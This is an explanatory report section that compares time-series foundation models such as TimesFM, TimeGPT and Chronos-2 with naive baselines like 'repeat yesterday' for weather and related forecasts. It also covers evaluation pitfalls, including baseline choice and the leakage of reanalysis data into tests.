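The closest parallel is from October 2026. Talaei, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of In-Situ Soil Moisture and Temperature*, tested Google's TimesFM 2.0 on sensors at a dry nature reserve about 210 km from Melbourne. The sensors recorded soil moisture and the temperature inside their own housing, a stand-in for air temperature, every 15 minutes from October 2024 to April 2025. TimesFM received the latest 21 days. Its rivals included the last value, "repeat yesterday" and the average for the same time of day over the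 previous week. These are the average errors for temperature:

| Forecast | 1 hour ahead | 24 hours ahead | 168 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.89 °C | 4.01 °C | 5.04 °C |
| Last value | 1.73 °C | 3.82 °C | 5.06 °C |
| Repeat yesterday | 2.43 °C | 3.82 °C | 5.06 °C |
| Average of the previous week | 2.84 °C | 3.53 °C | 2.81 °C |

One hour ahead, TimesFM had about half the error of the best rule. A full day ahead, it lost to all three.

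The last value and "repeat yesterday" tie at 24 and 168 hours because both then repeat the latest reading, which comes from the same time of day as the target. The last value is therefore strongest as a baseline at a lead of exactly 24 hours. TimesFM was well ahead for the first eight hours, so it might still have beaten "repeat yesterday" on average over the full 24 hours. Scoring only the 24th hour could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from scoring all 24, even with the same forecasts.

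The paper's headline figure, that TimesFM beat the best rule by 21 to 76% at short range, overstates the model's advantage. Talaei and colleagues chose one rule for each quantity, the one with the lowest average error over all lead times, and used it at every lead time. For soil moisture this was "repeat yesterday", which is a poor way to forecast the next hour. At a depth of 5 cm, TimesFM had 76% less error than "repeat yesterday" one hour ahead, but only 32% less than repeating the last value. At 30 cm, where moisture changes slowly, it had only 3% less error than repeating the last value.

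The weekly average's large win a week ahead also needs confirmation. The targets at 24 and 168 hours fall at the same time of day, so the average should forecast the same temperature for both. Yet that forecast was closer to the temperature a week later than to the next day's. This could be chance, since the sensors are at most 2.5 km apart and share the same weather, but an average that accidentally included days after the start of the forecast would produce the same pattern. The comparison with the last value is safer. TimesFM was 5% worse than the last value a day ahead and level with it a week ahead.

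Training a model on the reserve's own data did not help. Talaei and colleagues fitted CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to all the earlier records and gave it weather readings as well. Its error for shallow soil moisture a day ahead was 2.5 times TimesFM's. CatBoost did worst when it had the least training data, so at a new site with a few months of records, the main alternative to a foundation model is a simple rule.

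### When yesterday is a good guide

"Repeat yesterday" is much harder to beat on some series than on others. As before, let s be the standard deviation around the average and r the correlation between values a day apart. The rule has a mean squared error of 2s²(1 − r), while forecasting the average has an error of s², so the rule is better only if r is above 0.5. In the earlier example of daily temperatures, the correlation was 0.8 one day ahead but only 0.41 four days ahead, so the average is the better forecast at four days.

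Shared bicycles are less regular. In March 2025, the data scientist Anita Graser tested TimeGPT, an earlier commercial foundation model, on the number of bikes available at docking stations in Vienna. The dataset covers 120 stations, and Graser used hourly values from May to mid-August 2019, or about 100 days. Graser's *The quest for a fair TimeGPT benchmark* gives the results as root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than MAE does:

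| Forecast | 1-hour horizon | 12-hour horizon | 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 2.32 | 4.84 | 5.67 |
| ARIMA, fitted automatically | 2.26 | 5.15 | 6.39 |
| Historical average | 7.02 | 7.02 | 7.04 |
| Repeat yesterday | 7.87 | 7.73 | 7.87 |

Here "repeat yesterday" was the worst method. Its error was 12% higher than the historical average's, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4 between one day's count and the next. Graser suggests that operators restock the stations at irregular times, which would make yesterday's count a poor predictor of today's.

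TimeGPT had 28% less error than "repeat yesterday" over 24 hours, although its history was about as short as the one summer Timestral had when it lost in Paris. So a short history is not always a serious handicap. It matters less when yesterday's values predict today's poorly and when the forecast covers a single day in the same season.

TimeGPT's lead was much smaller against ARIMA, a more demanding baseline. TimeGPT was 2% worse than ARIMA over one hour, 6% better over 12 hours and 11% better over 24. Graser did not include a separate baseline that repeats the last value, which would probably have done well one hour ahead because the number of bikes at a station often barely changes in an hour.

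Graser chose the Vienna data because TimeGPT had probably trained on the New York bike data used in an earlier test. The Vienna records had also been online for some time, so Graser could not rule out that TimeGPT had trained on them too. Labbe's test guarded against this better because it used fresh weather data.

### The last value as a forecast range

Timestral forecasts a range of outcomes, so a tester also needs a simple range to compare it with. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, builds one from the last value. The method is as follows:

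1. Use the latest value as the forecast.
2. Calculate the size of every past change from one step to the next.
3. Sort these changes from smallest to largest, and find the one that about 95% of them don't exceed. With 799 past changes, this is the 760th.
4. Add that amount to the latest value and subtract it to get the upper and lower limits.

If the temperature is 18 °C and 95% of past hourly changes were 1.4 °C or less in either direction, the range for the next hour is 16.6 to 19.4 °C. This method is an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set the width of a range. This method needs no training and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

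Manokhin tested this range on 2,217 real series, from minute-by-minute to daily data. Each method forecast one step ahead, saw the actual value and then forecast the next, 300 times per series. The measure was the Winkler score, for which lower is better. For a 95% range it is

width of the range + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

A range 3 °C wide scores 3 if it contains the outcome, and 7 if the outcome is 0.1 °C outside it, so a forecaster can't do well by making every range very wide or very narrow.

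The simple range did better than many methods that are more complex. It beat NPTS, which draws its forecasts from past values, giving more weight to recent ones, on 73% of the series. It was about level with quantile regression, which estimates the limits of the range from recent values. It lost to SPCI, which adjusts its ranges as the behaviour of the series changes, on 76% of the series, and its score was typically 29% higher than SPCI's (lower is better). The simple range contained the outcome 91% of the time, slightly less than the intended 95%.

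The collection includes 21 weather series with readings ten minutes apart. The simple range beat NPTS on 18 of them and lost to SPCI on all 21. The last value is a strong forecast of weather ten minutes later, but a good method could still improve on it.

The results were very different on six other datasets with longer horizons of 24 hours or 30 days. The simple range came last of eight methods and contained the outcome only 76% of the time. It is based on one-step changes and doesn't widen with the horizon. A version based on "repeat yesterday" did better beyond two or three hours. DeepNPTS, a trained neural network, had a lower average error than either but was badly overconfident, as its 95% ranges contained the outcome only 66% of the time.

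None of the methods in these tests was a time-series foundation model, so the study can't show whether Timestral would beat the simple range. It does show how much the right baseline depends on the horizon. Manokhin proposes choosing between the last value and the seasonal rule by comparing two typical errors in the history. For hourly data these are

last value, h hours ahead: median of |yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ|

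repeat yesterday: median of |yₜ − yₜ₋₂₄|

In a similar comparison for temperature, using averages instead of medians, "repeat yesterday" becomes more accurate than the last value at about two hours ahead. If the temperature swings by 10 °C between night and afternoon in a smooth daily wave, its average change over h hours is 6.4 × sin(πh/24) °C, which is 0.8 °C after one hour, 1.7 °C after two and 6.4 °C after twelve. "Repeat yesterday" missed by 1.5 °C on average in the earlier temperature example. The last value alone is therefore a very easy baseline to beat in a test of 12-hour temperature forecasts.

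### Missing baselines on the standard datasets

Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) write in *Seeking SOTA* that many research papers have left out naive baselines. Their critique concerns nine datasets on electricity, traffic, exchange rates, illness and weather that became the standard test of long-range forecasting after 2021. Most of these datasets have such strong and stable cycles that old methods can forecast them well. In one case they cite, researchers compared several neural networks with each other on forecasts of exchange rates up to two years ahead, but not with a naive rule that would have beaten them all.

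Saqur and colleagues tested an autoregressive model, a simpler relative of ARIMA that dates from 1951. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, its mean squared error over 96 hours was 0.358, compared with 0.460 for PatchTST and 0.421 for an early version of TimesFM used zero-shot. On similar data with finer time steps, the autoregressive model did worse than a version of IBM's small foundation model TTM, with an error of 0.299 against 0.283. They took most of the neural results from other papers, so some of the differences may come from the set-up.

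*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) also argues that foundation models have a limited advantage. It found that zero-shot accuracy depended heavily on the fields a model had trained on. Even after further training on the target data, large models were not consistently much better than small ones built for the task.

Several of the objections in *Seeking SOTA* apply to weather tests. Temperature has strong daily and yearly cycles, so a model may beat naive baselines by learning patterns that a fitted linear model could also have learned. Labbe included naive baselines, which many of the criticised papers did not, but a fitted autoregressive model would also have been useful.

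The standard weather dataset is also too short to test whether models can use yearly patterns. Its 52,696 readings at ten-minute intervals cover one year. Researchers train on the earlier part and test on the later part, so a model trained only on this dataset has no training data from the test season. A three-year history, like Labbe's, avoids that problem.

Saqur and colleagues' most direct objection is that researchers claim skill at weather forecasting without comparing their models with dedicated weather models. Some papers report forecasts 30 days ahead on the standard weather dataset, but GraphCast, a leading AI weather model, is typically reliable for only 10 to 12 days, even though it uses far more information.

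### What one station's record leaves out

Tomorrow's temperature in Paris depends partly on air that is somewhere else today. A cold front moving at 40 km/h is nearly 1,000 km away the day before it arrives. A thermometer in Paris shows almost no trace of the front until it is close, so past temperatures there can't be used to predict when it will arrive. Timestral could use local pressure and wind as extra series, which might give a few hours' warning.

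A physical weather model starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere and calculates how it will change, using equations for the movement and heating of air. *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of South Asian monsoon forecasts, describes the models of the European weather centre ECMWF. One physical model covers the world on a 9 km grid up to 10 days ahead. A set of 50 runs with slightly different conditions extends to 15 days and shows how uncertain the forecast is.

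AI weather models replace the physics equations with a neural network but still forecast the whole atmosphere. ECMWF trained its AIFS model on reconstructed global weather from 1979 to 2018. The model forecasts temperature, humidity and wind at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and conditions at the surface, in six-hour steps. Unlike a model given only one thermometer's readings, it can therefore represent a front over the Atlantic.

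The irreducible error of 1.44 °C in the earlier example of next-day temperatures therefore applies only to a forecaster who has only past temperatures to work from. A forecaster who can also see an approaching front could have a smaller error.

Data from neighbouring stations can close a small part of the gap. In *WxFM-XL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two foundation models, Timer and Sundial, to forecast each station separately from 96 hours of history. They then trained a small network to correct these forecasts using the links between stations. For temperature in the Chinese province of Hunan, the correction lowered Sundial's mean squared error by 12% at both 24 and 96 hours, which reduces the typical error by about 6%. It lowered Timer's mean squared error by only 3%. Some of the gain may come from training on local data rather than from the neighbours.

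### Swiss stations against a physical model

*PeakWeather* (Zambon, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of hourly wind at 160 Swiss weather stations, up to 24 hours ahead, over a year from October 2024. Amazon's Chronos-2 made zero-shot forecasts from 60 days of history, while other neural networks had trained on several years of Swiss data. One baseline repeated the last value and the other repeated the previous day's values. The physical model was ICON, which the Swiss weather service runs on a grid of about 1 km.

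The neural networks beat both naive rules by a wide margin at every horizon. Unlike TimesFM in Australia, they were still more accurate than the naive rules when forecasting a full day ahead. Wind has a weaker daily cycle than temperature and changes more erratically, so yesterday's wind is a poor predictor of today's.

Here too, a network that combined data from neighbouring stations was more accurate than a similar network that treated each station separately. Its average error was 1.010 m/s, 6% less than the other network's 1.076 m/s. It was also more accurate than ICON for about the first 12 hours, but ICON was better after that, especially for wind direction.

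ICON is weak in the first few hours, probably because a point on its grid doesn't exactly match the conditions at a station. Recent station readings reflect those local conditions, but they become less useful as new weather moves in. The 12-hour lead was achieved by a network with years of local training and access to neighbouring stations, so it isn't evidence that a zero-shot model such as Chronos-2 or Timestral could do the same.

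For temperature, the networks that used neighbouring stations did better than both Chronos-2 and ICON over the 24 hours, even at stations left out of their training. ICON may have been at a disadvantage, because Zambon and colleagues adjusted its temperatures for altitude differences at a stated rate of 0.06 °C per metre, about ten times the usual value. If that isn't a misprint, the adjustment would have added large errors wherever ICON's terrain was higher or lower than the station.

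Timestral and naive baselines such as "repeat yesterday" all lack information about approaching weather, so beating those baselines doesn't show that Timestral could compete with a weather service, which has that information. Timestral can produce nearly 43 days of hourly temperatures in one pass, but after the first week or two they can contain little more than seasonal norms.

### Weather forecasts as an input

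Mistral lists weather forecasts as a possible input to Timestral in its announcement, and doesn't present the models as a replacement for those forecasts. For example, a factory could give Timestral a forecast of tomorrow's temperature to predict the load on its cooling system.

*FETS Benchmark* (2026) ranks foundation models on energy series with and without covariates, and its results suggest that these extra inputs can help. Chronos-2's average rank improved from 5.19 without them to 3.63 with them, and TiRex-2's improved from 6.82 to 5.47. The benchmark's statistical grouping does not clearly separate either model's two versions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

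A tester has to use weather forecasts that were available at the time of the prediction. The weather inputs in *FETS Benchmark* include an ECMWF forecast issued at least nine hours before the energy forecast begins and the ERA5 reanalysis, which includes later observations. ERA5 gives a model information that no real user would have had. Using it in a test on Paris temperatures would be an even worse mistake, because the input would contain nearly the exact values the model was supposed to predict.

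If Timestral received a proper weather forecast for Paris, that forecast would replace "repeat yesterday" as the useful baseline. Timestral would have to improve on it, for example by correcting a regular error at one station.
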